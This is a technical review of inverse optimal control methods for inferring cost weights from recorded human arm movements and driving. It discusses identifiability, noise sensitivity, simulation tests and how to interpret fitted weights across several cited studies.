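All torque weights in the table are for torque in newton-metres. Every row predicts the same movements, yet a researcher who used the third row might report that people ignore torque, while one who used the fourth might report that they ignore acceleration. The penalty selects one of the equivalent weight vectors but adds no evidence for that vector over the others.

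When features are only nearly duplicates, a penalty can reduce the error in the estimated weights as well as make them unique. It helps if the true weights are close to the values the penalty pulls the estimate toward, and otherwise it can make the estimate worse. Cross-validation does not show which is the case, because it compares predictions, and these barely change when the weights move along the poorly determined direction.

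A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values has no effect if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, because the penalty is then constant. If a bilevel estimator leaves the scale free, it can shrink all the weights towards zero by the same factor without changing the predicted movement, so the penalty still fails to select features. The penalty can select features only if something else fixes the scale, such as a known weight or the scatter of the demonstrations in a maximum entropy model.

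Merging duplicate features is more honest because the analyst reports $w_a + 0.04\,w_\tau = 1$ as the weight of one combined feature and makes no claim about its parts. This loses no predictive power as long as the inertia stays the same. When the person picks up a heavy object, the combined cost weight changes by an amount that depends on the unknown division between acceleration and torque, so the merged model can no longer predict the movement.

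### Posteriors and sets of weights

A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior over the weights to give a posterior distribution rather than a single estimate. A ridge estimate is the peak of the posterior for a normal prior centred on zero, but the posterior's width also shows how uncertain the weights are. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.99, suppose there are 100 demonstrations and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. The posterior standard deviation is then about 0.07 in the direction in which both weights rise together. In the direction in which one rises and the other falls, the prior supplies half the information and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71.

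Along a direction that the data do not constrain, the prior alone determines the posterior. If the prior for the single joint is uniform between all weight on acceleration and all weight on torque, the posterior mean lies halfway between them however many recordings there are. Plotting the prior next to the posterior makes this easy to notice, whereas a posterior mean reported alone can be mistaken for something learned from the data.

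Set-valued estimation does not require choosing a prior. Panchea and Ramdani (2015), in *Towards Solving Inverse Optimal Control in a Bounded-Error Framework*, assume that the errors stay within known bounds and look for all parameters compatible with the data. In the acceleration–jerk reach, a 1% error in peak speed gave a simple set of this kind, with $w_aT^2/w_j$ between about 0.1 and 19. For exact duplicates, the set contains the whole segment of weightings from all acceleration to all torque.

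Sets from different movements can be intersected, like the solutions of the pooled equations. If the intersection is empty, either the bounds are too tight or the model is wrong. The main weakness is that the bounds are hard to choose. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a bound that covers every sample in a long recording may have to be wide, but if the bound is too narrow, one bad sample can exclude the true weights.

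With either approach, the analyst can carry the uncertainty into a prediction by solving the forward problem for many weight vectors from the posterior or the set and comparing the resulting movements. For the single joint with its usual load, the movements will all coincide. With a moment of inertia of 0.4 kg m², the sum $w_a + I^2w_\tau$ ranges from 1 when all the weight is on acceleration to 4 when it is all on torque, so the predicted movements differ, and the analyst can report their range instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

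## Simulations in which the true weights are known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the weights, solves the forward problem, adds noise to the resulting trajectory and gives it to an estimator. The researcher can then compare both the estimated weights and the movement they produce with the originals. With recordings of a person, an analyst can report a range of plausible weights but cannot check whether it contains the true ones.

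Only simulations with known weights measure weight error directly, but most make the estimator's task unrealistically easy. The estimator usually has the same features, dynamics and end conditions that generated the data, and often the same time steps. Researchers in other fields that deal with inverse problems call this an inverse crime. Failure under these conditions is strong evidence against an estimator, but success shows only that it can work when the model is right.

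### Residual estimation at a tenth of a degree

Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, studied residual estimation on simulated movements at several noise levels. Their analysis uses the singular values of the matrix that multiplies all the unknowns in the KKT conditions. In the notation of the rank theorems, this is

$$J = \begin{bmatrix} \Phi & C^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{bmatrix} w \\ \nu \end{bmatrix} = 0 .$$

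With noisy data, no vector solves the equation exactly. The natural estimate is the right singular vector for the smallest singular value, because no other vector of the same length leaves a smaller residual.

The simulated system was a planar arm with two joints. According to Bečanović and colleagues, the simulations showed that even very small noise can lead to completely different weights, and that noise of 0.1 degrees caused large errors in both the weights and the trajectory. An error of 0.1 degrees moves the end of a one-metre link by less than 2 mm.

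Differentiation explains part of this. With samples 0.01 seconds apart, errors of 0.1 degrees add noise of about 43 rad/s² to the raw second difference, while a smooth reach with Bečanović and colleagues' arm needs joint accelerations of only about 5 to 10 rad/s².

The multipliers can cause a further problem if the analyst normalises them together with the weights. A discretised reach has five weights but more than 450 multipliers. If all the weights are zero and every position equation has the same multiplier, the residual is only about 1% of the length of the multiplier vector. When noise raises the residual of every realistic weighting above this level, the weight entries of the smallest singular vector may be close to zero, and rescaling them to a normal size magnifies their errors. Removing the multipliers first, or normalising only the weights, avoids this.

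In the doctoral thesis *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne*, Colombel (2022) studies the matrix $J$ on ten trajectories and treats singularity, identifiability and feasibility as separate conditions. The first two correspond to the rank conditions, which require $J$ to have exactly one singular value close to zero. Even then, the resulting weights may be negative, which the model does not allow.

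### Moving the data onto the optimal trajectories

Colombel, Daney and Charpillet then proposed to correct the trajectory before estimating the weights. They describe this method, Projected Inverse Optimal Control, in *Holistic vision of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022), and presented it at a conference in 2023. Given a recording $y$, it looks for the nearest trajectory $s$ that satisfies the rank condition:

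$$\min_s \|y - s\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \det\left(J(s)^\top J(s)\right) = 0 .$$

The determinant is zero exactly when some nonzero combination of weights and multipliers makes the residual zero. Residual estimation then computes the weights from $s$ instead of $y$, so it no longer has to handle noise directly.

Colombel and colleagues argue that the older estimators also project the recording onto the set of optimal trajectories. If the recording is already optimal, the estimators all return the same weights, but otherwise they move it to different points in the set.

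A small example shows the difference. Suppose that two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe a whole trajectory, and that the features are $x^2+y^2$ and $(x-1)^2+4(y-1)^2$. Let the weights sum to one, with weight $w$ on the second feature. The optimal trajectory is then

$$x = w, \qquad y = \frac{4w}{1+3w} ,$$

which traces a curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Equal weights give $(0.5, 0.8)$. If noise moves the recording to $(0.5, 0.9)$, the nearest point on the curve has $w = 0.54$, whereas minimising the squared residual gives $w = 0.62$. The movement predicted by the residual estimate is also further from the recording than the true movement is.

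Some trajectories satisfy the rank condition even though no non-negative weights can explain them. In the example, the curve continues beyond $(1,1)$ to points such as $(2, 8/7)$, which requires weights of $-1$ and $2$. The analyst therefore still has to check the signs of the weights.

The method fails when one feature is a multiple of another. Two columns of $J$ are then proportional for every trajectory, so the determinant is always zero and the nearest trajectory that satisfies the condition is the noisy recording itself. When two features are nearly proportional, the determinant is small everywhere, and a solver with a finite tolerance may stop before it has removed much of the noise.

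The determinant also causes numerical trouble, as Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*. Because $\det(J^\top J)$ is never negative, it has a minimum wherever it is zero, and its gradient vanishes there. A standard solver uses the gradient of a constraint to compute its next step, but here the gradient gives no direction at the trajectories that satisfy the constraint. Dahmani and colleagues avoid the determinant in their own method, but they test that method on recordings of people, where the true weights are unknown.

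Computing the determinant is also slow. Bečanović and colleagues note that this forced the method to represent movements as low-degree polynomials instead of sample by sample. Colombel discusses the choice of degree as one of the method's limits. For example, in a reach from rest to rest, six end conditions determine a polynomial of degree five, so a fit of that degree would return the minimum-jerk path however the person moved between the endpoints.

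### One reach with up to ten degrees of noise

Bečanović and colleagues keep the sample-by-sample representation and search for the weights, the trajectory and the multipliers at the same time:

$$\min_{w,\,z,\,\nu} \|q(z) - q_{\text{rec}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(z)\,w + C(z)^\top\nu = 0, \quad h(z) = 0 ,$$

where $q(z)$ and $q_{\text{rec}}$ are the fitted and recorded joint angles. Residual estimation imposes the optimality conditions on the recording, which noise prevents from satisfying them. Here they apply to the fitted trajectory $z$, which can satisfy them exactly. The aim is the same as in bilevel estimation, but there is no inner loop, and the average computing time fell from 8.240 to 0.549 seconds. First-order conditions do not guarantee a minimum, but Bečanović and colleagues report that no maxima or saddle points appeared in their simulations.

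The test uses the paper's 1.2-second arm reach, with five features and 120 samples. It covers 11 noise levels between 0.1 and 10 degrees for each joint, which gives 121 combinations, and each search started from random weights. Only a few combinations produced a large error in the weights. The trajectory error rose steadily with the noise, but the joint angles still matched well at some of the levels where the weights were wrong. The paper attributes this result to correlated features.

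The reported trajectory errors are hard to interpret. The median was 2.37 degrees, with noise of about 2.5 degrees at the first joint and 0.1 degrees at the second. The paper describes the error as the distance to the true movement, but 2.37 degrees would be surprisingly large for that distance. Five weights have only four independent ratios, and the best fit of four unknowns to 240 noisy angles should come within about half a degree of the truth. The reported error is much closer to the noise, so it may be the distance to the noisy recording. If so, the steady rise in error would occur even with perfect weights and is little evidence about the estimator.

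The scattered weight errors could come from unlucky samples of noise or poor starting points as well as from the noise levels, because each combination of levels was tried on only one noisy reach. Repeating each combination many times would help separate these causes. Bečanović and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest fitting several demonstrations together to reduce overfitting.

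They also leave out limits on torque and posture, because limits complicate the calculation of how the optimal movement responds to the weights. When a limit becomes active, the movement's rate of change with the weights can jump. Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a torque measured just below its limit was actually at the limit. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) addresses this by relaxing the conditions that separate active limits from inactive ones, so the analyst does not have to classify every sample strictly.

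### A walking model with deliberate mistakes

The estimators so far were given the correct model, but Rebula and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong. Their simulated walker moves in a vertical plane and has a torso, two thighs and two shanks. The demonstration is one step that minimises a weighted sum of squared hip torque, squared knee torque and squared rate of torque change.

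The simulations used four sets of weights, one with equal weights and three that each emphasised a single feature. Changing the weights strongly affected the gait. Penalising hip torque more heavily reduced the hip feature from 0.098 to 0.036 and raised the knee feature from 0.081 to 0.204. Three features with such different effects should be fairly easy to separate.

Their estimator works by comparing steps:

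1. It generates random variations of the demonstrated step and replaces each with the nearest step that the model can perform.
2. It looks for weights under which the demonstration costs less than all of these alternatives.
3. It solves the forward problem with the new weights, adds the resulting step to the alternatives and repeats the search, up to 25 times.
4. It returns the weights whose step came closest to the demonstration.

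With the correct model and no noise, the average error in the weights was below 1% at both the normal speed and a faster one. Rebula and colleagues then introduced one mistake at a time.

| Mistake | Weight error | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 5% of each signal's range | Lowest of the four | Highest of the four |
| Legs 10% too heavy in the estimator's model | In between | High |
| Walking speed 10% too high in the estimator's model | In between | High |
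| Three irrelevant features in the list | Highest of the four | About ten times lower than in the other three tests |

Someone judging the tests by trajectory error alone would have trusted the wrong one most. The noise result is not so strange, because the comparison is with a noisy recording that no physically possible step can match, and a good estimator should not reproduce the noise. Rebula and colleagues suggest that replacing each random variation with a feasible step smooths the data and makes the weights more robust.

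The irrelevant features measured torso angle, step length and foot height, and they received substantial weight only when the true weights were equal. In that case, the search found weights close to the true ones, then found weights that fit slightly better but put substantial weight on the irrelevant features. The last step of the procedure selects the weights that best reproduce the movement, so it discarded the more accurate ones.

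Similarly, in the worst cases with the wrong leg mass or speed, an early set of weights produced a closer match than the correct weights. This is expected when the model is wrong. If the model's legs are too heavy, for example, the true weights no longer produce the observed step, and the wrong weights may partly compensate for the extra mass.

The true weights in such a simulation are a reliable reference only if the forward solver is reliable. Rebula and colleagues ran each forward problem from 15 slightly different starting points and kept the best result, because the solver could stop at a poor local minimum. If it did so when generating the demonstration, another step would have a lower cost under the true weights, and an estimator that compares costs could correctly reject those weights.

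### Why the two errors disagree

In simulations by Rebula and colleagues and by Bečanović and colleagues, the trajectory error was small but the weight error was large when some combination of features could imitate the true cost. Noise and model errors affected the trajectory error more than the weights. With 0.1 degrees of noise, residual estimation got both the weights and the trajectory wrong.

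The one-joint reach with acceleration and jerk shows how large the disagreement can be. Time is in units of the movement's duration, and the two weights sum to one. The weight error in the table is the straight-line distance between the two weight vectors, and it can be at most 1.41.

| True weights (acceleration, jerk) | Estimated weights | Weight error | Largest position error in a 30 cm reach |
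|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.27 | 0.7 mm |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.13 | About 4 mm |

The estimate in the first row has ten times the weight error but only about a sixth of the position error. A different unit of time would change the weight errors but not the position errors, so a weight error has little meaning unless the researcher states how the features are scaled.

Dahmani and colleagues derive a formula for how the optimal trajectory changes with the weights. In the notation of the rank theorems, with an orthonormal $Z$, it is

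$$D = -Z\left(Z^\top H Z\right)^{-1} M B .$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost plus the constraints times their multipliers, and $B$ converts changes in $r-1$ free weights into changes in all $r$, keeping their sum at one. Multiplying a change in the free weights by $MB$ gives the resulting imbalance in the feature gradients. The trajectory moves to restore the balance, and it moves less where the cost curves more sharply. When features are correlated, some combination of the columns of $MB$ is small, so the weights can change a lot with little effect on the trajectory.

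This sensitivity also depends on the true weights. In the one-joint reach, raising the acceleration weight from zero initially moves the hand by 0.08 mm per unit of weight. At weights of (0.9, 0.1), the rate is about 7 mm per unit. The same measurement error can therefore cause an error in the weights about 90 times as large near pure jerk as at (0.9, 0.1). A simulation with a single true weight vector, such as that of Bečanović and colleagues, does not show how accurate the method would be for a person with different weights.

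### Whether singular values give a warning

The ratio $\kappa$ of the second-smallest to the smallest singular value is meant to show whether a recording determines the weights. In the recovery-matrix simulations, waiting until this ratio was high kept the average weight error below 1%. Neither Bečanović and colleagues nor Rebula and colleagues compare their weight errors with the ratio, so they do not test whether a low ratio predicts large errors.

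It should work for near duplicates in clean data, where the two smallest singular values are both small. Adding the irrelevant walking features would probably have made the second-smallest value drop sharply, a useful warning that was missing from the trajectory error.

But noise can make the ratio $\kappa$ high even when the recovered weights are wrong. For the same noisy 30 cm minimum-jerk reach, with position errors of 0.1 mm, one column of the matrix contains the fourth differences and the other contains the sixth differences with a minus sign. The noise makes the second column tens of thousands of times larger than the first, so $\kappa$ is about 270,000, far above the threshold of 45 in the recovery-matrix simulations. But the corresponding singular vector still wrongly puts practically all the weight on acceleration.

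Scaling both columns to the same length lowers the ratio to about 15. The estimated weights are then equal in size but opposite in sign, because noise in the fourth difference is closely correlated with noise in the sixth. A check for negative weights would reject this estimate. The effect should be weaker for the recovery matrix, which needs lower derivatives, but its ratio alone also cannot show whether large singular values come from the movement or the noise.

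The singular values of $D$ would be more relevant for bilevel estimation, which compares movements rather than gradients. Dahmani and colleagues suggest future work on the rank and conditioning of this sensitivity to find redundant features.

An analyst can also use simulation to check a particular recording. They simulate the same task many times with the estimated weights and the noise level of the real sensors, then estimate the weights again from each simulation. If the new estimates scatter widely while the predicted movements agree, the recording does not determine the weights well enough, whatever $\kappa$ is. The analyst should repeat this with other weights that fit the recording, because the sensitivity may differ at those weights.

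### More demonstrations or different ones

Bečanović et al. and Rebula et al. each estimate the weights from one demonstration at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether more demonstrations, or more varied ones, would have corrected the wrong weights. *Structure and Conditioning* varied the number of demonstrations for its linear two-mass system, and using 33 times as many only halved the typical weight error.

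The one-joint reach suggests that a more informative movement can improve the weight estimates much more than repetition. For a 30 cm reach with $kT = 1$, raising the ratio of the acceleration weight to the jerk weight by 10% changes the hand's position at any moment by at most 0.008 mm. If the reach takes three times as long, the largest change is about 0.06 mm, eight times as much. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of repeats, so matching one slow reach would take more than 60 fast reaches, each with the same number of samples as the slow one. This comparison assumes that the weights are the same at both speeds, which may not be true for a real person.

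## Recordings of human movement and driving

Nobody knows the true weights behind a person's movement, and the person may not minimise a weighted sum of the listed features. Researchers therefore report how closely the model fits the recordings, how well it predicts recordings left out of the fit, and whether different people or methods give similar weights.

A bad fit can rule out a cost, but costs that produce the same movement fit equally well. Predicting further repetitions of the same task shows whether the model has fitted noise, but it reveals little about identifiability, because weight vectors that give similar predictions for the recorded repetitions will usually do so for new ones too. A new task is a better test if the rival weights predict different movements for it.

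Similar weights across people are harder to interpret. The people may share a cost, but the method can also produce the similarity, for example if every fit starts from the same values and the data do little to change them. If two methods infer different costs from the same recordings, at least one of those costs must be wrong.

### Pointing at a bar

Berret and colleagues designed their pointing task to make candidate costs easier to tell apart. In their simulations, minimizing hand jerk and minimizing torque change produced similar paths when the targets were fixed points. The paths differed clearly when bars replaced the points, because the cost then also determined where the movement ended.

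The participants sat with the bar at 85% of their arm's length, closed their eyes and quickly touched it at any height they liked. They started from five postures, with the elbow anywhere from straight to bent by 120 degrees, and repeated each movement 20 times. This gave 2,000 movements in total.

The fit used eight features. Five were squared hand jerk, joint jerk, joint acceleration, torque and torque change. The others were the geodesic length, the absolute work done by the joint torques (called energy), and effort, which penalises the motor command. For 15 of the 20 people, bilevel estimation gave essentially a mixture of energy and joint acceleration. The average error per person ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm, with a mean of 3.6 cm.

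Berret and colleagues then fixed the weights at ten for energy and one for joint acceleration, and compared this mixture with each cost alone. The result depended on what they measured:

- Joint acceleration or joint jerk alone predicted the final height best, with an error of about 5 cm. The mixture was off by about 8 cm and energy alone by about 11 cm.
- People's hands followed concave paths from four of the five postures. For the two postures where the curve was slight, the joint-smoothness costs predicted strongly convex paths, energy alone made the paths too concave, and the mixture came close.
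- The joint-smoothness costs always make the shoulder and elbow move in proportion. People's joints moved much less in proportion from two other postures, which the mixture reproduced.

Path shape is stronger evidence than average error for including energy in the cost. When Berret and colleagues fitted only the two postures with slightly concave paths, their search found no combination of the eight features that reproduced the curvature without energy. A feature outside those eight might do equally well.

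Berret and colleagues' evidence on smoothness is weaker. In the one-joint reach, varying the cost from pure jerk to pure acceleration changes the hand's position by at most 1.6 cm over 30 cm, less than the average fitting error here. Because joint acceleration and joint jerk are so similar, they draw a conclusion only about "joint smoothness" in general.

They also restarted the search from random weights and repeated the analysis with a second measure of distance between trajectories. The weights were fairly stable across restarts, and the conclusions held under both measures. This makes it less likely that the search stopped at a poor local minimum. But a search can return to the same minimum every time even when the error hardly rises around it, so the restarts do not show how much the weights could change without making the fit much worse.

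Comparing torques can also separate costs that predict similar paths. The experiment in *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* varied the speed of pointing and the load on the forearm. A purely kinematic cost and a composite cost predicted the hand's position about equally well, but their predictions differed greatly in how much the motion of one arm segment helped to drive another. On an index of this help, the average error was 1.49 for the kinematic cost and 0.18 for the composite. The index was between about 0.5 and 0.95 for the recorded movements, while the kinematic cost often predicted negative values. The composite is clearly the better model of these movements, although this does not establish its exact weights.

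### Letting the weights change during a movement

A person might weigh costs differently at the start and end of a reach. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides each movement into equal segments and gives each segment its own weights. It uses the bar-pointing recordings of two people and seven features: energy, geodesic length, and the squares of hand velocity, joint velocity, joint acceleration, joint torque and torque change.

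They fitted the weights separately for each posture with a maximum entropy method, using ten trials from one person. They then predicted that person's other ten trials and all 20 trials of the second person. The table gives the average joint-angle errors in degrees.

| Recordings | Constant weights | Six segments | Eight segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials used for fitting | 10.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Other trials, same person | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
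| Trials of the second person | 11.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

Dividing the movement into six segments clearly improved the predictions, including those for the second person. Using eight segments instead of six improved them further for the first person but not for the second, so the extra weights may have captured one person's habits. From one of the postures, the error was already only 4.3 degrees with constant weights, and eight segments reduced it only to 3.8.

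Dividing a movement into eight segments increases the number of weights from seven to 56. In their 2026 study of 15 people from the same experiment, Mehrdad and colleagues used a new set of seven weights for every two samples. These weights cannot be unique for a single posture. At each sample, the optimality conditions give at most one equation for each of the two joint torques, so two samples give at most four equations for seven weights. A movement of 70 samples would have 245 weights, or 244 ratios, but at most 140 equations. Only the requirement that weights not be negative could reduce the ambiguity.

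Using three trials for each person and posture does not help, because under the model these repeats differ only by noise. Fitting all five postures together is more promising, because it gives up to 20 equations for the same seven weights.

The joint-angle error was 9.6 degrees when each person and posture had its own weights. With one set of weights per person for all postures, the error averaged 12.5 degrees across the five postures, and it also averaged 12.5 degrees with a single set for everyone. The weights therefore fit best in the case where the count shows they cannot be determined. The equal errors in the other two cases suggest that people have much in common, or at least that personal differences are small compared with the model's errors.

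Mehrdad and colleagues report a lower overall error of 11.17 degrees for the shared weights, and a 27% improvement over the constant weights of Berret and colleagues. The 11.17 is probably a copying mistake, because it does not match the average of the five posture results and is also their figure for one posture in the person-by-person fits. The five posture results give an improvement of about 20%.

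Even this improvement may not be due to the changing weights, because Berret and colleagues used a different list of features and chose their weights to match hand paths, while Mehrdad and colleagues chose theirs to match joint angles and velocities. A fairer baseline is constant weights fitted with the new method, which gave an error of 10.4 degrees for one person in the 2025 study, compared with the 15.4 degrees that Mehrdad and colleagues report for the older weights. The shared weights were also tested on new trials, but only from the 15 people whose data had been used to fit the model.

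### A constant cost that looks like a changing one

Both studies of changing weights found a large weight on joint acceleration near the start and end of the reach, and Mehrdad and colleagues found a smaller one in the middle. They suggest that people avoid sudden commands at the start and stabilise the hand at the end. A one-joint calculation shows how the same pattern could arise from a cost that never changes.

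Let squared acceleration be the only feature, with a weight $w(s)$ that can vary with the fraction $s$ of the movement completed. If position and velocity are fixed at both ends but acceleration is free, the optimality condition is

$$\frac{d^2}{ds^2}\left(w\,\ddot q\right) = 0 .$$

The product $w\,\ddot q$ must therefore be a straight line in time. For a minimum-jerk movement, acceleration is proportional to $s(1-s)(1-2s)$, so the condition holds exactly when

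$$w(s) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{s(1-s)} .$$

This weight is lowest halfway through and rises steeply towards both ends. If someone minimises only jerk, with a constant weight, a model that minimises only acceleration would thus fit their movement perfectly, and they would appear to care about acceleration most at the start and end.

Eight segments are enough to approximate the minimum-jerk movement closely. If the first and last segments have 4.4 times the weight of the middle two, and the segments in between have intermediate weights, the predicted and minimum-jerk movements differ by at most 0.9% of the total rotation. For a joint that turns by 60 degrees, that is about half a degree, far below the errors in the table.

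End conditions may explain why the estimator would need such weights. The 2025 model requires zero velocity at the start and end but does not restrict acceleration, and the 2026 model lists no condition on acceleration either. With a constant weight on acceleration, the optimal movement would start and stop abruptly, with the largest accelerations at the two ends. People usually start and stop more gently, and raising the weight at the ends makes the model do the same. One could test this explanation by requiring zero acceleration at both ends, adding joint jerk to the features, and checking whether the weights still rise there.

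The method's updates may also favour acceleration. Each update in the 2025 study changes the weights in proportion to a weighted sum of the differences between predicted and recorded features, unless a weight would become negative. The weights of features with large numerical values therefore tend to change by large amounts. For a minimum-jerk rotation of one radian in 0.7 seconds, the acceleration feature is about 24 times the velocity feature when measured in radians and seconds. Refitting in other units would show how much this matters.

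The changing weight on acceleration cannot resolve the dispute over energy. If joint acceleration is the only feature, the two joints move in proportion however the weight changes with time, so the weight affects the timing of the movement but not its path or final height. The cost must include another feature, one that depends on the arm's geometry or dynamics, to reproduce the curved paths.

Both analyses of the bar-pointing data include joint acceleration, and both need another cost to curve the path. Berret and colleagues use energy for this, while Mehrdad and colleagues find a contribution from torque change and little from energy. The analyses also used different features, end conditions and measures of error, so we cannot tell which of these choices caused the disagreement. Fitting both mixtures to the same recordings with everything else equal would be a more direct test.

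### Checking the features before fitting

Before estimating weights, an analyst can check whether any weights could explain the recording. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the distance from the recording to the nearest movement that is optimal for some non-negative weights. If this distance is much larger than the measurement error, the feature list or some other part of the model must be wrong.

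For convex features and constraints, it is easy to check whether a recording is optimal for some choice of weights, because the optimality conditions are linear in the weights and multipliers. If it is not optimal, finding its exact distance from the nearest optimal movement is usually intractable, so Bečanović and colleagues calculate bounds on that distance for quadratic features. A local search finds a nearby optimal movement, whose distance from the recording is an upper bound. A convex relaxation, an easier problem whose minimum cannot be higher, gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is large, no choice of weights can fit the recording well.

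They prefer this distance to the optimality residual because a good value for the residual varies greatly from problem to problem. A distance in degrees or centimetres is easier to compare with the sensors' accuracy.

We can roughly make this check for the bar-pointing data using the ratio of peak to mean speed. In a straight reach with zero acceleration at both ends, mixtures of acceleration and jerk costs give ratios between 1.5 and 1.875. Berret and colleagues report ratios of about 1.8 to 2.1. They cut each recording where the speed fell below 5% of its peak, and the same cut would lower the minimum-jerk ratio from 1.875 to about 1.66. People also spent 42% of the movement accelerating, whereas these mixtures predict exactly half.

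No weights on acceleration and jerk can correct either mismatch in this simple model. The real arm had two joints and moved along a curve, so other features may account for some of the mismatch. But Berret and colleagues found that their full mixture also made the slowing-down phase too short.

A small distance is much less informative. Adding a feature can never increase the distance, because its weight can be zero. A long list will therefore fit well whether or not people care about everything on it. Letting weights change over time has the same effect, because each feature in each segment acts as a separate feature. The proofs of Bečanović and colleagues also allow many weight vectors to produce the same optimal movement. The test can reject a feature list, but the analyst still needs a rank or sensitivity analysis to find out whether the weights are unique.

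### Driving

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied maximum entropy fitting to driving, with acceleration and jerk among the features. More recent work also models how drivers respond to one another.

In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) study 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. They treat the vehicles as players in a game, in which each vehicle's best plan depends on what the others do. The cost penalises longitudinal and lateral acceleration, departures from the desired speed and lane, short gaps to the vehicle ahead, and predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. It does not penalise jerk. For each vehicle, they estimate eight weights, a preferred speed and a delay in perceiving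 the other vehicles.

The weight on staying in the lane is the same for every vehicle, which fixes the scale but makes differences between drivers harder to interpret. If one driver cares less about the lane than the others do, the fit may instead give that driver larger weights on everything else.

The fitted model reproduces the recorded trajectories with a mean position error of 1 metre. For 96 vehicles left out of the fit, with only their routes known, the error rises to 7.42 metres. The alternative models have larger errors, including a version in which the vehicles plan independently, but that version's error is only 0.33 metres larger in cross-validation.

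Khakpour and colleagues report that the data do not identify the weights on steering and on predicted conflicts, and the form of the cost suggests why. The conflict term falls to about 1% of its maximum when the predicted distance between two vehicles is 9 metres, so data from a driver who never comes close to crossing traffic contain little information about its weight. The steering term penalises lateral acceleration, but the prescribed lane route already largely determines the path, and recorded paths typically strayed only 0.3 metres from that route.

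These two weights matter a great deal in other situations. Of the simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, 43% ended in a collision. When Khakpour and colleagues set both weights from safety and comfort targets and strengthened the penalty on contact, the collisions disappeared, though the stronger penalty probably explains some of this improvement. A designer who took the original weights as measurements of caution could have built a simulator that fitted ordinary traffic well but failed in emergencies.

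A model that passes the demanding test of predicting new drivers' behavior can still have inaccurate weights. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), pairs of people drove small vehicles next to each other. At each recorded moment, a planner generated possible movements for the next three seconds, and a maximum entropy model estimated how likely the driver was to choose each one. The features used the partner's actual future path instead of a predicted one, so that prediction errors would not distort the weights.

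The model was fitted ten times, each time with one of the ten pairs left out. On average, the movement closest to the one the driver made ranked above about 90% of the alternatives, with similar results for every pair. The mean log-likelihood was −3.360 for the pairs left out and −3.346 when the model was fitted to all ten, so there was almost no overfitting.

However, equal weights on all features gave −3.786, compared with −4.774 for choosing at random. Equal weights therefore achieved about 69% of the fitted weights' improvement over chance. The fitted weights are better, but much of the model's success comes from the choice and scaling of the features. To judge how well the data determine each weight, we would also need to know how much the weights changed when each pair was left out.

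Weights can also be stable because they barely move from their starting values. In *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025), which studies intersections without traffic lights, all the shared weights start at 1 and remain close to 1 after training. The paper's explanation is that the cost terms have similar scales, so the initial balance is already nearly optimal. That is possible, but the weights would also stay close to 1 if the data had little influence on them. Starting the search from several values would help distinguish these explanations.

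The same paper estimates individual weights and finds that smaller weights usually accompany higher speeds and stronger positive accelerations. It interprets a small weight as low sensitivity to safety and therefore as aggressive driving. But people also drive faster on an empty road or when they are late. Supporting the interpretation would require comparing drivers in similar traffic or showing that a driver's weight stays low in a different situation.

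### Does a large weight mean that a person cares?

When a feature has a large fitted weight, researchers often infer that the person cares about it. This is reasonable when the weight stays stable across tasks and helps predict movement in a new task where other costs predict it wrongly. For example, if someone appears to save energy when pointing at a bar, the same weights should predict how their path changes when they pick up a load. The experimenter would have to choose a load for which a cost without an energy term predicts a different path.

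Berret and colleagues found that most of their participants had similar mixtures of costs, and that removing the energy cost made it impossible to reproduce the paths from two postures. They also report accurate predictions when the endpoint was known in advance, but this test could do little to distinguish the costs, because different costs predict similar paths to a fixed endpoint.

Unlike its weight, a feature's share of the total cost does not depend on units, but a change in the share is not evidence that a person's preferences changed. In the experiments with different speeds and loads, the kinematic share averaged 67% and fell when people moved faster or carried a load, even though the fitted weights stayed the same.

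When features are correlated, it is difficult to tell which of them a person cares about. A large weight on joint acceleration may reflect a dislike of joint jerk, and a large weight on torque change may reflect a dislike of either.

If a feature is left out of the cost, another feature that the person does not care about can receive a large weight. In the calculation with changing weights, the person minimised only jerk, but jerk was not among the listed features and acceleration received all the weight. Good predictions of further reaches of the same kind would not reveal the error. Changing the end conditions might, because a jerk cost with constant weight and an acceleration cost with changing weight would then predict different movements.

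People may also settle for a roughly optimal movement. In the pointing task, the hand's final position varied about three times as much along the bar as in the direction towards it. Berret and colleagues calculated that people could end at a range of heights while keeping the cost within 10% of its minimum. They suggest that people may aim to keep the cost below some threshold instead of minimising it. If so, habit or chance could decide the exact height, and anyone who estimates the weights by assuming an exact minimum would mistake that height for a preference.

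Two of the 20 participants pointed at widely varying heights, and their fitted weights on energy were zero. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method detected a different cost. However, they fitted each person's average movement, which may not resemble any movement that someone this variable actually made. The fitting errors for these two were 6.1 and 6.2 cm, among the largest in the group, so the zero weights are weak evidence that these two participants did not care about energy.
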